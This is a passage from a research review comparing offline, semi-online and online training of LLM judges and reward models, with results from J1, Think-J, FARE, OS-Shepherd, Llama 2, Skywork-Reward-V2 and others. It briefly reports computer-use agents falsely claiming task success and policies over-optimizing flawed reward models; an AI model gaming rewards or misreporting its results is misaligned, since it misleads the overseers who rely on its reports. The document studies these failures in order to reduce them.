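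Part of the 8B lead also disappears when a judge must be right in both answer orders. On PPE Correctness, J1 changed its verdict on 36.8% of pairs when the answers swapped places, against 25.7% for EvalPlanner. J1's consistent accuracy was therefore only 39.1%, against 37.3% for EvalPlanner. Whitehouse and colleagues raised J1's figure to 43.9% by rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders. They put both orders of a pair in the same training batch to make this reward easy to compute, but the idea isn't specific to online training. Lin and colleagues used the same test as a filter in their offline loop for image judges.

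Changing the form of the judgment appeared to have a larger effect than any of this. Whitehouse and colleagues trained another 8B judge to score one answer at a time from 0 to 10, with a reward of 1 if the better answer got the higher score. It reached 57.7% on JudgeBench, against 42.0% for the pairwise version. This comparison favors the single-answer judge, because random scores without ties would be right half the time, while a random pairwise judge would be right in both orders only a quarter of the time. The untrained model, also scoring one answer at a time, reached 46.3%, with ties on 26.9% of pairs. Training cut the ties to 8.0%. Excluding ties, accuracy was about 63% both before and after training, so on this benchmark online training mainly made the judge give equal scores less often.

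### Think-J: offline and online from the same start

*J1* compared its judge with an existing one, whereas *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba and Nanjing University, trained both an offline and an online judge from the same starting point. The team selected 707 difficult and varied preference pairs, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write traces for them, and briefly trained a judge on those traces with supervised learning. They then continued its training in each of the two ways.

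The offline version uses a second model, called a critic, which is given the question, both answers and a verdict, and writes reasoning that leads to that verdict. If the judge gets a pair right, the critic writes a trace for the wrong verdict, which serves as the rejected output. If the judge gets it wrong, the critic writes a trace for the right verdict, which serves as the chosen output. This guarantees a DPO pair for every question, much as Ye and colleagues' true and false hints do. The loss adds a supervised term to DPO, and the developer can repeat the procedure.

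The online version uses GRPO with a reward for the correct verdict, a penalty for breaking the output format, and a term for how strongly the judge prefers one answer. Both versions trained on about 9,800 HelpSteer2 examples. The scores below are for RewardBench.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Supervised, 707 traces | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Then offline, with critic | 83.2 | 83.3 |
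| Then online, GRPO | 84.1 | 85.3 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model, same data | 83.9 | 77.3 |

Online training scored higher than offline training by 0.9 points on Llama, which is within sampling error, and by 2.0 on Qwen, which is about two standard errors. The 707 traces mattered more than the choice between offline and online training. Without them, the Llama judge reached 79.1 offline and 80.8 online.

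Huang, He and colleagues also ran the offline loop for three rounds on Llama, in one of the few judge experiments that compare repeated offline rounds with online training. On HelpSteer2 the judge scored 83.2, 82.5 and 83.2 after the three rounds, so the second and third added nothing. On HH-RLHF, an older dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, it scored 77.3, 78.4 and 78.9. The best Think-J judge trained on HH-RLHF from the same model scored 81.1, which must be the online one, since no offline round scored above 78.9. The extra offline rounds recovered 1.6 of the 3.8 points between the first round and online training. Huang, He and colleagues say that repetition improves the judge further, but they consider the repeated pipeline cumbersome and recommend GRPO.

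Their recommendation depends on how the online run is set up. With PPO in place of GRPO, the Llama judge fell to 73.2, below its score after the 707 traces alone. (The PPO scores for Qwen match those of a supervised baseline elsewhere in the paper in every category, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.) Results were just as sensitive to the reward weights. A 32-billion-parameter judge scored 90.5 with the best weights, 79.4 without the format penalty, and 74.8 with too much weight on preference strength. J1's developers, by contrast, saw no benefit from a format reward.

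The Bradley–Terry reward model is the baseline that needs neither repeated training rounds nor online sampling. On RewardBench, it tied with Think-J on Llama and lost by 8.0 points on Qwen. The Qwen result looks odd, because with the same training data, the reward model scored 91.8 in the Reasoning category when built on Llama and 61.4 when built on Qwen. On Llama, the reward model beat Think-J by 14 points on Reasoning and trailed it by 9 on Safety. On HH-RLHF, Think-J led by 1.4 points on Llama and 3.0 on Qwen.

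The judge may have an advantage over reward models when labels are noisy. Huang, He and colleagues split HH-RLHF into four groups by how much an outside reward model agreed with the human labels. Reward models trained on the two groups with higher agreement matched or beat Think-J. Those trained on the other two groups were much less accurate, in some cases below chance, while Think-J's accuracy held fairly steady.

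### How often the samples need refreshing

Many semi-online schedules fall between two rounds and continual sampling. The best measurements of them come from policies, so they are indirect evidence about judges. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with known answers and, separately, on WildChat requests scored by a reward model. They varied only the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model, then added a GRPO run for comparison.

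| Samples refreshed | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Every 100 updates (DPO) | 58.9 | 39.3 | | |
| Every 10 updates (DPO) | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Every 5 updates (DPO) | | | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Every update (DPO) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| Every update (GRPO) | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

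The first two columns give accuracy on mathematics. The last two use a version of GPT-4 as the judge, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rates are length-controlled.

Offline DPO gained less than half as much as fully online DPO on NuminaMath and AlpacaEval 2. Refreshing every 100 updates achieved about 95% of the online gain on NuminaMath, and refreshing every 10 updates achieved 97% on AlpacaEval 2. GRPO did no better than online DPO on most of these tests, although it came first on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. For policies, then, fresh samples mattered and the choice of loss made little difference.

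These results don't show how well two or three long rounds work. EvalPlanner trains for up to 1,000 updates before it samples again, ten times the longest finite interval that Lanchantin and colleagues tried. A judge trained that way could score anywhere between the offline and online rows. None of the judge studies here varies the interval.

### FARE: many rounds on fresh data

The largest semi-online experiment on judges is Salesforce's FARE, described in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wanted to train on far more data than earlier judges had used, and rejected online reinforcement learning as too slow and fragile at that scale. They also decided against training on traces from a stronger teacher model, because a teacher reasons differently from the model trained to imitate it.

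The training set has 2.5 million examples of five tasks: comparing two answers, finding the wrong step in a solution, checking an answer with a reference, checking an answer without one, and rating a single answer. The examples are split into separate batches. For each example in a batch, the current judge generates four reasoning traces, and rejection sampling keeps one of the correct traces at random. The judge is then trained on the kept traces with supervised learning, and the updated judge repeats the process on the next batch. A fixed share of the examples have their reasoning removed, leaving only the verdict.

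FARE never trains on an example twice, so new examples and a newer sampler always arrive together, as in EvalPlanner's second round.

| Judge | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench | When2Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, cold start | 48.3 | 40.6 | 60.5 | 78.1 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.3 | 43.6 | 64.8 | 79.9 | 64.8 |
| FARE-8B | 55.7 | 51.1 | 63.8 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
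| gpt-oss-20B | 59.4 | 50.5 | 71.7 | 89.9 | 61.3 |
| FARE-20B | 64.3 | 57.1 | 74.4 | 90.5 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70.3 | 58.3 | 77.8 | 92.0 | 70.0 |

FARE-20B improved on its starting model, gpt-oss-20B, in every column. FARE-8B apparently started from the cold-start checkpoint in the first row and also beat it in every column, but the standard release of Qwen3-8B, which had no judge training, scores slightly higher than FARE-8B on PPE Correctness and RM-Bench. The largest gains by far are on When2Call, a test of tool use. Xu and colleagues had made training data for it by planting errors in correct function calls, which suggests that these gains came more from the data than from the training loop.

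A larger model with no judge training is often better still. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B beats FARE-20B on four of the five tests, and GPT-5 scored 84.9 on JudgeBench. FARE-20B's advantage is its much smaller size.

FARE-8B scored 55.7 on JudgeBench and J1 8B scored 42.0, but the base models account for the difference, so these scores don't show that semi-online training works better than J1's training. J1 started at 32.3 and gained 9.7 points from 22,000 pairs, while FARE-8B gained 7.4 over its cold start from more than a hundred times as many examples. The ranking of the two models also depends on who runs the test. Xu and colleagues report 79.2 for FARE-8B on RM-Bench, but Chen and colleagues list it at 70.5, below J1's 73.4.

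FARE shows that a long semi-online loop can run stably on millions of examples. Its ablations vary the share of examples without reasoning and the order of the data, but not the number of rounds, so the paper doesn't show whether sampling once from the starting model would have done as well.

### Training that changes the kind of mistake

An online stage can also make a judge more useful without making it much more accurate. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces judges for agents that operate a computer. Such a judge reads a record of the agent's actions and some screenshots, then decides whether the agent completed its task. The paper also tested 27 existing models and found that their most common mistake was to accept a failed run, often because the agent had claimed success. Agents trained on such verdicts learn to make false claims.

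Sun and colleagues trained their own judge, OS-Shepherd, in two stages. The first was supervised training on 96,600 judgments that strong models agreed on. For the second, they looked for runs that the judge got wrong in its most likely answer but sometimes got right when they sampled its answers at random. They collected about 3,100 examples, mostly failed runs that the judge had accepted, plus some ordinary successes for balance. They then trained the judge with GRPO for about 150 updates, with eight traces per example.

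| | Accuracy | Successes recognized | Failures caught | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, full benchmark | 76.7 | 98.9 | 59.9 | 79.4 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B, full benchmark | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, hard subset | 39.4 | 97.7 | 14.1 | 55.9 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B, hard subset | 60.2 | 66.3 | 57.6 | 61.9 |

The table covers both stages together, but Sun and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy gain to the supervised stage. After the GRPO stage, the judge was about as good as before at telling success from failure overall, but it caught more failures and rejected more real successes. Accuracy alone can mislead on the hard subset because seven in ten of its runs are failures, so a judge that becomes stricter gains accuracy almost automatically. Accuracy there rose by 20.8 points, while the average in the last column rose by 6.0.

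That tradeoff can be worthwhile for a developer who plans to train agents on the verdicts. It is unclear whether it required online training, because the second stage changed the examples as well as the algorithm. Sun and colleagues compare the second stage with stopping after the first, not with a second offline round on the same 3,100 examples.

Chen and colleagues instead looked for changes in their judge's reasoning. The judge writes a list of criteria, decides which answer is better on each one, and then gives an overall verdict. They first trained it with supervised learning on 20,000 traces from a larger model, then with GRPO on 5,000 further examples, rewarding only the overall verdict. For a 4-billion-parameter judge, GRPO raised accuracy from 83.1 to 83.5 on RewardBench and from 72.1 to 73.2 on RM-Bench.

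On HelpSteer3, which includes written human feedback, the judge's accuracy on the overall verdict rose from 72.8% to 74.9%. But the share of individual criteria it decided correctly fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, and its criteria matched the human ones less well. Another language model did the matching and grading, so the exact figures may be somewhat off, but the training curves also show rewards for the verdict rising as agreement on the criteria fell.

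The two-way verdict has the same weakness here, and fresh samples made it worse. Chen and colleagues addressed this by showing the judge's criteria, one at a time, to a small frozen model that never saw the overall verdict. They rewarded the judge for agreeing with that model, and also used reference criteria to guide the judge during training. Together, these changes raised accuracy to 65.8% on individual criteria and 76.7% on the overall verdict. On the 4-billion-parameter judge, they added 1.8 points on RewardBench, compared with 0.4 for GRPO on the verdict alone. A developer could use the same frozen model to filter traces between offline rounds.

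## How developers retrain reward models as their systems change

The judges discussed so far learn from their own traces and compare answers from datasets built in advance. Developers of AI assistants have another reason to repeat training, because their reward models can become stale. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from, and its scores may become less accurate.

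Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) give an example of this kind of failure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They gave a reward model two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. In one, the writer admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was fluent and detailed but had mistakes, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win). The reward model scored the second much higher. People had written both answers, and Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward model failed because it had trained only on answers from language models. A policy that learned to write answers like the second would get high scores, and the old comparisons might contain nothing to correct the error.

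Reinforcement learning makes such errors more likely to matter because it favors whatever scores highest, including answers that the reward model overrates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, called over-optimization. Training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's scores, but people's actual preference for the answers rises for a while and then often falls. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers is one way to limit over-optimization.

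Unlike a judge loop that reuses fixed pairs, this loop adds new answers each round, and often new human labels for them. The argument that gains must run out on a fixed set of labels therefore doesn't apply. But any improvement could come from having more labels, and a developer might have gotten the same improvement by collecting them all in the first round.

### Anthropic's weekly updates

Bai and colleagues were early users of this loop for a general assistant. Each round had three steps:

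1. Train the best policy they could against the current reward model.
2. Have crowdworkers talk to that policy and choose the better of two answers at each turn.
3. Mix the new comparisons with the existing ones, and train a new reward model and a new policy.

They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. They already had 44,000 comparisons of answers from their initial model, and 52,000 of answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so they showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

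An experiment on over-optimization had motivated the updates. Bai and colleagues split their earlier comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores for about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training scored it higher. They attributed the gap to a shortage of comparisons between very good answers, and newer policies could supply such answers.

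The final reward model was right on 74% of held-out comparisons from the initial model, 70% of those from the best-of-several answers, and 67% of those from the weekly policies. Bai and colleagues interpret this decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. The reward model had trained on all three kinds of comparison, so the decline isn't evidence of staleness. A reward model's accuracy on the newest answers can therefore fall from round to round even if retraining is working. A test for staleness would compare an old reward model with a retrained one on the same new answers.

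Bai and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only answers from the initial model, and the other drew about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. They trained a reward model on each dataset and a policy against each reward model, with the same settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed dataset. Its advantage didn't come from more labels, because the datasets were about the same size.

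The experiment leaves some doubt about how much the weekly updates helped. A third of the mixed dataset came from the best-of-several answers, which require an early reward model but no weekly retraining. The two policies also trained on partly different prompts. The crowdworkers changed during the project, probably for the better, so the later labels may have been more accurate.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

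Meta used the same approach on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 1.4 million human comparisons, which Meta collected in weekly batches while training five successive versions of its chat model. Before each new round of tuning, Meta gathered comparisons of answers from the latest versions, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on answers unlike its training data.

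Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. Reward-model accuracy generally rose as the batches accumulated, and it had not leveled off by the end. This doesn't show how much the freshness of the answers mattered, because each later reward model was also trained on more comparisons. The final helpfulness reward model was right on 63.2% of Meta's helpfulness comparisons. Its accuracy was 80.7% when annotators had rated one answer "significantly better", but only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure.

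Up to the third version, Meta trained each policy only on the best answers sampled from the previous version. The third version was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier versions, so Meta began to include the best answers from all earlier rounds. *Llama 2* reports considerable improvement from this change but gives no figures.

Reward models can forget in a similar way. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a learned reward that compares a student model's answers with those of a teacher. If the reward trains only on the student's latest answers, it may stop penalizing older mistakes that the student can still make. The proposed method therefore draws the student's answers from a mixture:

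$$q_t=(1-\rho)\,\pi_t+\rho\,h_t$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current student, $h_t$ is a stored pool of its earlier answers, and $\rho$ is the share of answers taken from the pool. If $\rho$ is zero, the reward model learns only from the latest answers.

Meta trained Llama 3 in repeated rounds too. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), training the largest version (405 billion parameters) on its own generated data did not help and could make it worse. For programming tasks, Meta added an outside check by running the code and its tests. Each round's improved model then generated better training data for the next.

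Earlier versions of Llama 3 also judged code, giving one point for correctness and one for style. At first, Meta kept only samples that earned both points, but benchmark scores fell because this filter removed too many answers to difficult prompts. Meta fixed this by revising some answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. Repeated training of a judge carries the same risk if it drops every question for which the current model produces no correct verdict.

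These records show that Anthropic and Meta found new rounds worthwhile, but they are weaker evidence of how much the repetition itself contributed. Between the first and fifth versions of Llama 2's chat model, Meta added comparisons and prompts, retrained the reward model, and added PPO to a method that had relied on picking the best sampled answers, so the results can't show what a single round with the same 1.4 million labels would have achieved. Anthropic's experiment with equal-sized datasets comes closer to answering that question.

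### Four rounds under controlled conditions

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated the loop. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human annotators, so its scores counted as the true reward. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models being trained had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the policy answered 1,000 prompts, the large model labeled pairs of answers, and a new small reward model was trained on the labels. The policy was then trained against the small model for 6,000 PPO steps.

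They varied three parts of the loop, and ran most versions with eight random seeds:

| Part of the loop | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Newest only; a sample from all rounds; all comparisons | All comparisons did best |
| Reward used to train the policy | Newest reward model; average or lowest score from all of them; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models; combining scores helped more with larger ones |
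| Starting point for the policy | Original policy; latest policy; a blend of earlier weights | Original policy was the most reliable |

Retraining the reward model over several rounds reduced over-optimization. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original reached about 200. By the fourth round, policies that started from the original weights kept a positive true reward even at high divergence, regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on. When the reward model was trained on all the comparisons, the gap between the learned and true rewards narrowed with each round. Gains leveled off after about three rounds for most methods, and some over-optimization remained after four.

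In the version that used only the newest comparisons, the fourth-round reward model had no more labels than the first-round one, and the algorithm reuses the same prompts. The resulting policy still did much better, so fresh answers helped even without extra labels. Using all the comparisons worked better still, but required four times as many labels by the fourth round. A run with 4,000 labels on the original policy's answers would show how much of the remaining advantage came from the number of labels alone.

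Starting each round from the latest policy worked badly because a better reward model often couldn't repair a policy that had already over-optimized. The average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting again from the original policy avoided this but limits how far training can go. EvalPlanner's second round continues from the latest judge, but its filter uses fixed labels, so the judge has no learned reward to exploit.

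Wolf and colleagues also consider whether the loop must eventually settle. They call a reward model stable if retraining it on answers from a policy trained with it produces the same reward model. An existing theorem guarantees steady convergence to a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only slightly. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a small change in scores can make a very different answer score highest. Developers therefore can't use the theorem to determine how many rounds are enough.

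The exact number of useful rounds will probably be different for large assistants. The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards, and the simulated annotator, unlike a changing group of people, applied the same preferences throughout.

### When the reward model doesn't need refreshing

A reward can also remain accurate while the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on problems with known answers, using a judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct as the reward. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. A developer would have little reason to retrain the judge during such a run, although 100 steps may not have changed the policy enough to expose the judge's weaknesses.

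Monitoring can help a developer decide when to retrain. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking how scores are distributed, how often different checks disagree, and which answers get unusually high rewards but do poorly in independent tests. If these measures hold steady, it may not be worth collecting another batch of human comparisons yet.

### Skywork's eight rounds of data curation

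The Chinese developer Skywork used repeated rounds to improve the labels on existing answers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started with preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, many of them with unreliable labels. Each of their eight rounds worked as follows:

1. *Training.* A reward model learns from pairs that language models have labeled.
2. *Finding weaknesses.* Testing the reward model on pairs that people have checked shows where it is wrong or unsure. A search then finds similar pairs in the public pool, up to eight for each mistake and fewer for each correct but uncertain prediction.
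3. *Labeling.* Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples in their prompts. People label some pairs themselves, and both sets feed into the next round.

The eight rounds produced about a million pairs. Skywork then used the resulting reward models to filter tens of millions more automatically, accepting many labels that agreed with the best reward model and sending those that disagreed to language models. It trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the final dataset of 26 million pairs.

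During these rounds, the reward model's mistakes determined which labels to check next. Staleness was not a factor, because the answers did not come from a policy that was changing between rounds. Developers who have the resulting dataset can train a reward model on it without repeating the rounds.

The version based on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 69.1 for Skywork's previous reward model from the same base. It also scored 83.4 on PPE Correctness and 92.8 on RM-Bench, about 10 points above the much larger J1 70B on each. A well-curated dataset can evidently matter more than repeated or online training of a judge, at least for a developer who only needs scores.

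It is less clear how much the eight rounds contributed. In an experiment with an early version of the dataset, scores rose as curated pairs accumulated, but the largest gains came in the automatic stage, which added the most data. That stage depended on reward models from the earlier rounds, so those rounds contributed to its gains. More data alone was not enough, since adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model.

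Liu and colleagues compared labeling methods only within the first round, because repeating the full process for every variant was infeasible. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human labeling raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labeled examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than using the models alone.

The way people labeled the pairs mattered even more. In a separate test, the initial reward model scored 71.0. It reached 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and 74.2 when they also had detailed guidelines and could use search engines and other tools. The groups of pairs used in this test had produced scores up to 0.6 points apart, so the 0.4-point gain may be noise. The 3.2-point gain suggests a developer should improve the labeling procedure before paying for another round.

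### Synthetic comparisons

New human labels are expensive, so developers can also use a reward model to label new answers for its own training. *West-of-N* (2024), an early example, samples several answers to a prompt, has the current reward model pick the best and worst, and uses them as a new preference pair. A new reward model is then trained on equal parts original and synthetic pairs.

This method improved accuracy on held-out human preferences about as much as adding more human comparisons did, and more than two other ways of generating synthetic pairs. It worked whether the original reward model had learned from human or synthetic labels.

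These gains show that a reward model can benefit from new answers without new human labels, but they don't show that the method can fix staleness. If the current reward model scores confident mistakes too highly, it may select one as the best answer, and the next reward model may learn the same error. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers should avoid many close comparisons, but a stale reward model is most likely to be wrong about the highest-scoring ones.

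## Whether a better benchmark score makes a more useful judge

Most reported gains from extra rounds are in accuracy on fixed pairs of answers, but developers mainly use judges to choose the best of several answers and to supply rewards while a policy trains. Judges with higher benchmark scores generally choose better answers, although how much better is hard to predict. The scores are a less reliable guide to which judge will train the best policy.

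### Choosing the best of ten answers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, introduced JETTS, a benchmark that tests judges on the first job. It covers eight datasets in mathematics, coding and instruction following. For each question, a language model writes one "greedy" answer, always taking the most probable next word, and nine more by random sampling. The judge compares all 45 possible pairs, and the answer with the most wins is its choice. The judge's score, called normalized helpfulness, is

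$$h=\frac{p_{\mathrm{judge}}-p_{\mathrm{greedy}}}{p_{\mathrm{oracle}}-p_{\mathrm{greedy}}}$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{judge}}$ is the accuracy of the answers the judge chooses, $p_{\mathrm{greedy}}$ the accuracy of the greedy answers, and $p_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a perfect chooser. If the greedy answers are right 50% of the time, the judge's choices 56% and a perfect chooser's 80%, then $h$ is 0.2. A negative $h$ means the developer would do better to use the greedy answer and skip the judge.

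| Judge | Normalized helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best reward model tested | 0.113 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

On JETTS, Self-Taught Evaluator, which was trained in repeated rounds, achieved about a tenth of the possible gain. SFR-Judge, which Salesforce trained in one round on far more data, achieved about a sixth. SFR-Judge also scores higher on RewardBench. Salesforce developed JETTS too, but a Skywork judge ranked first. That judge gives verdicts without written reasoning, so a judge doesn't need good reasoning traces to do well on JETTS.

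Two judges with similar RewardBench scores can differ widely in usefulness. The two sizes of Skywork-Critic are only about four points apart on RewardBench, but the larger one is more than four times as helpful on JETTS. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier because the two answers in each pair come from different models, so a judge can often pick the right one by its style. In JETTS, all ten answers come from the same model.

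Judge training can also help with some kinds of question and hurt with others. Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to judge but not trained for it, chose answers about as good as those from greedy decoding. Specialized judges of similar size did much better on instruction following and somewhat better on mathematics, but worse on code, sometimes by a wide margin. On the two mathematics datasets where Zhou and colleagues could count votes, no judge reliably beat taking the most common final answer.

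They also gave judges' written critiques to the original model and asked it to revise its answer. No judge's critiques produced revisions that beat both the greedy answer and ordinary reranking. The critiques often focused on style and missed real mistakes. One hope for later training rounds is better reasoning, and this experiment would test for it directly.

### FARE before and after training

The comparison in FARE is cleaner because Xu and colleagues ran the trained judge and its seed model on JETTS with the same prompt. FARE-20B went through about ten rounds of training. The table gives the accuracy of the answers each judge chose from those Llama-3.1-8B wrote.

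| Dataset | Greedy answer | Chosen by gpt-oss-20B (seed) | Chosen by FARE-20B | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (hardest level) | 24.7 | 29.8 | 49.9 | 53.5 |
| GSM8K | 85.7 | 93.8 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| CHAMP | 29.3 | 35.9 | 42.2 | 60.0 |
| MBPP+ | 54.5 | 63.5 | 68.3 | 76.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 63.4 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench | 31.7 | 39.3 | 41.2 | 56.8 |

The first three datasets are mathematics and the others are code. On MATH, training raised normalized helpfulness from 0.18 to 0.87, while FARE's gain on PPE Correctness was only 2.7 points. A modest benchmark gain can therefore accompany a very large gain in practical usefulness.

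The exception is MATH, where FARE-20B beat its seed by 13.7 points, averaged over the four models that wrote answers, compared with 0.8 to 4.7 points on the other five datasets. MATH was also a source of FARE's training questions, and Llama-3.1-8B was one of the models that wrote its training answers. Xu and colleagues removed overlapping text from the training data, so FARE probably wasn't trained on the test questions, but it was trained on very similar material.

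With its standard prompt, which asks only for a verdict, FARE-20B beat SFR-Judge 70B by 14 points on MATH and Skywork-Critic 70B by 21. It also chose answers better than Self-Taught Evaluator. FARE's training therefore carried over to choosing answers, though this comparison also can't separate the effect of the repeated rounds from that of the new examples in each round.

A smaller test of other training methods had similar results. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) used judges to pick winners in knockout tournaments of eight pieces of creative writing. The winners picked by a judge trained with the paper's method had a win rate 7.6 percentage points higher than those picked by a judge trained with a variant of GRPO, and 2.0 points higher than those picked by a judge trained with a simpler version of the paper's method.

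### Supplying rewards to a policy

Xu and colleagues also used FARE as a verifier in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on questions from many subjects, and FARE decided whether each answer matched a known reference. With FARE-20B as the verifier, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 45.2. They report the other results as relative differences, which imply the approximate scores below.

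| Verifier during training | Policy's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.3 | |
| String matching | about 39.6 | 5.3 |
| General-Verifier | about 41.3 | 7.0 |
| FARE-8B | about 43.1 | 8.8 |
| FARE-20B | 45.2 | 10.9 |

String matching alone produced about half the gain that FARE-20B did. FARE-20B's gain was about 4 points larger than that of General-Verifier, a model other researchers had trained on the same kind of questions. The experiment didn't test the seed model, gpt-oss-20B, as the verifier. The seed might have produced much of the same gain, since it scored 83.6 on VerifyBench-Hard, a test of verification, and FARE-20B scored 85.1.

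Matching an answer to a reference is also easier than deciding which of two essays is better. For open-ended requests, *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter judge to choose DPO pairs for an in-house policy. This policy scored higher on AlignBench, a Chinese-language test of assistants, than one trained on GPT-4o's choices. A specialized judge can therefore choose good training data, but the experiment doesn't compare weaker and stronger versions of that judge.

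### A less accurate judge that trained a better policy

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, made that comparison for creative writing. People's votes on every new story would have been too costly, so a large "gold" judge took their place. The experiment had four stages:

1. *Gold judge.* They trained Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the more popular story labeled as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs and gave verdicts without reasoning.
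2. *Smaller judges.* The gold judge labeled about 21,800 further pairs, which they used to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "Answer-only" judges learned the verdict by supervised training. "Thinking" judges wrote reasoning first and learned by GRPO.
3. *Policies.* Each judge then trained a policy through online DPO. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders.
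4. *Scoring.* The gold judge compared stories from different stages of training and converted the results into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning a comparison.

Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges did at every size. But policies trained by answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, and their peaks were 126 points higher on average across all eight. Policies trained by thinking judges also fell further from their peaks, losing 130 points by the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges.

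In another experiment, Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge every 50 steps of a single training run and used each version to train a policy.

| Judge training steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with gold judge (%) | 59.7 | 61.5 | 64.5 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

The judge from step 250 trained a better policy than the judge from step 300, which had a higher benchmark score. If this result is reliable, the last 50 steps raised the score but made the judge less useful. A developer who picks the most accurate checkpoint after each round could therefore choose a less useful judge.

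The evidence for this reversal is thin. The only remaining record of it is a chart with fitted curves. The 3.1-point difference in accuracy is less than two standard errors on 1,000 pairs, if the two judges' mistakes are independent. Ratings also vary a lot between snapshots. In a related run, the rating of a policy trained with an untrained thinking judge rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps.

That related run shows the danger more clearly. With a trained thinking judge providing the reward, the policy peaked at 803 on the gold judge's scale and then dropped to 501 over 140 steps, while the trained judge's rating of it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. This is reward over-optimization, and the judge's accuracy on the original stories did not indicate that it would happen.

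Raychev and colleagues use the DPO loss to explain why accuracy is an incomplete guide. Let $\Delta$ be the log-ratio for the better story in that loss minus the log-ratio for the worse one. If $\ell_+$ is the loss with the correct label and $\ell_-$ the loss with the stories swapped, the difference between their gradients is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell_- - \nabla_\theta \ell_+ = \beta\,\nabla_\theta\Delta.$$

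The harm from a wrong label therefore depends on the pair. Two judges with equal accuracy can push the policy in different directions if they err on different pairs. The pairs also come from the changing policy rather than from the benchmark. Raychev and colleagues did not measure these effects, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

### How far to trust the reversal

Raychev and colleagues state several limits:

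- The gold judge is a model, and its agreement with Reddit votes doesn't show that people would prefer the stories it rates highly late in training.
- Answer-only and thinking judges differ in training method as well as format, so the result doesn't show that reasoning is harmful.
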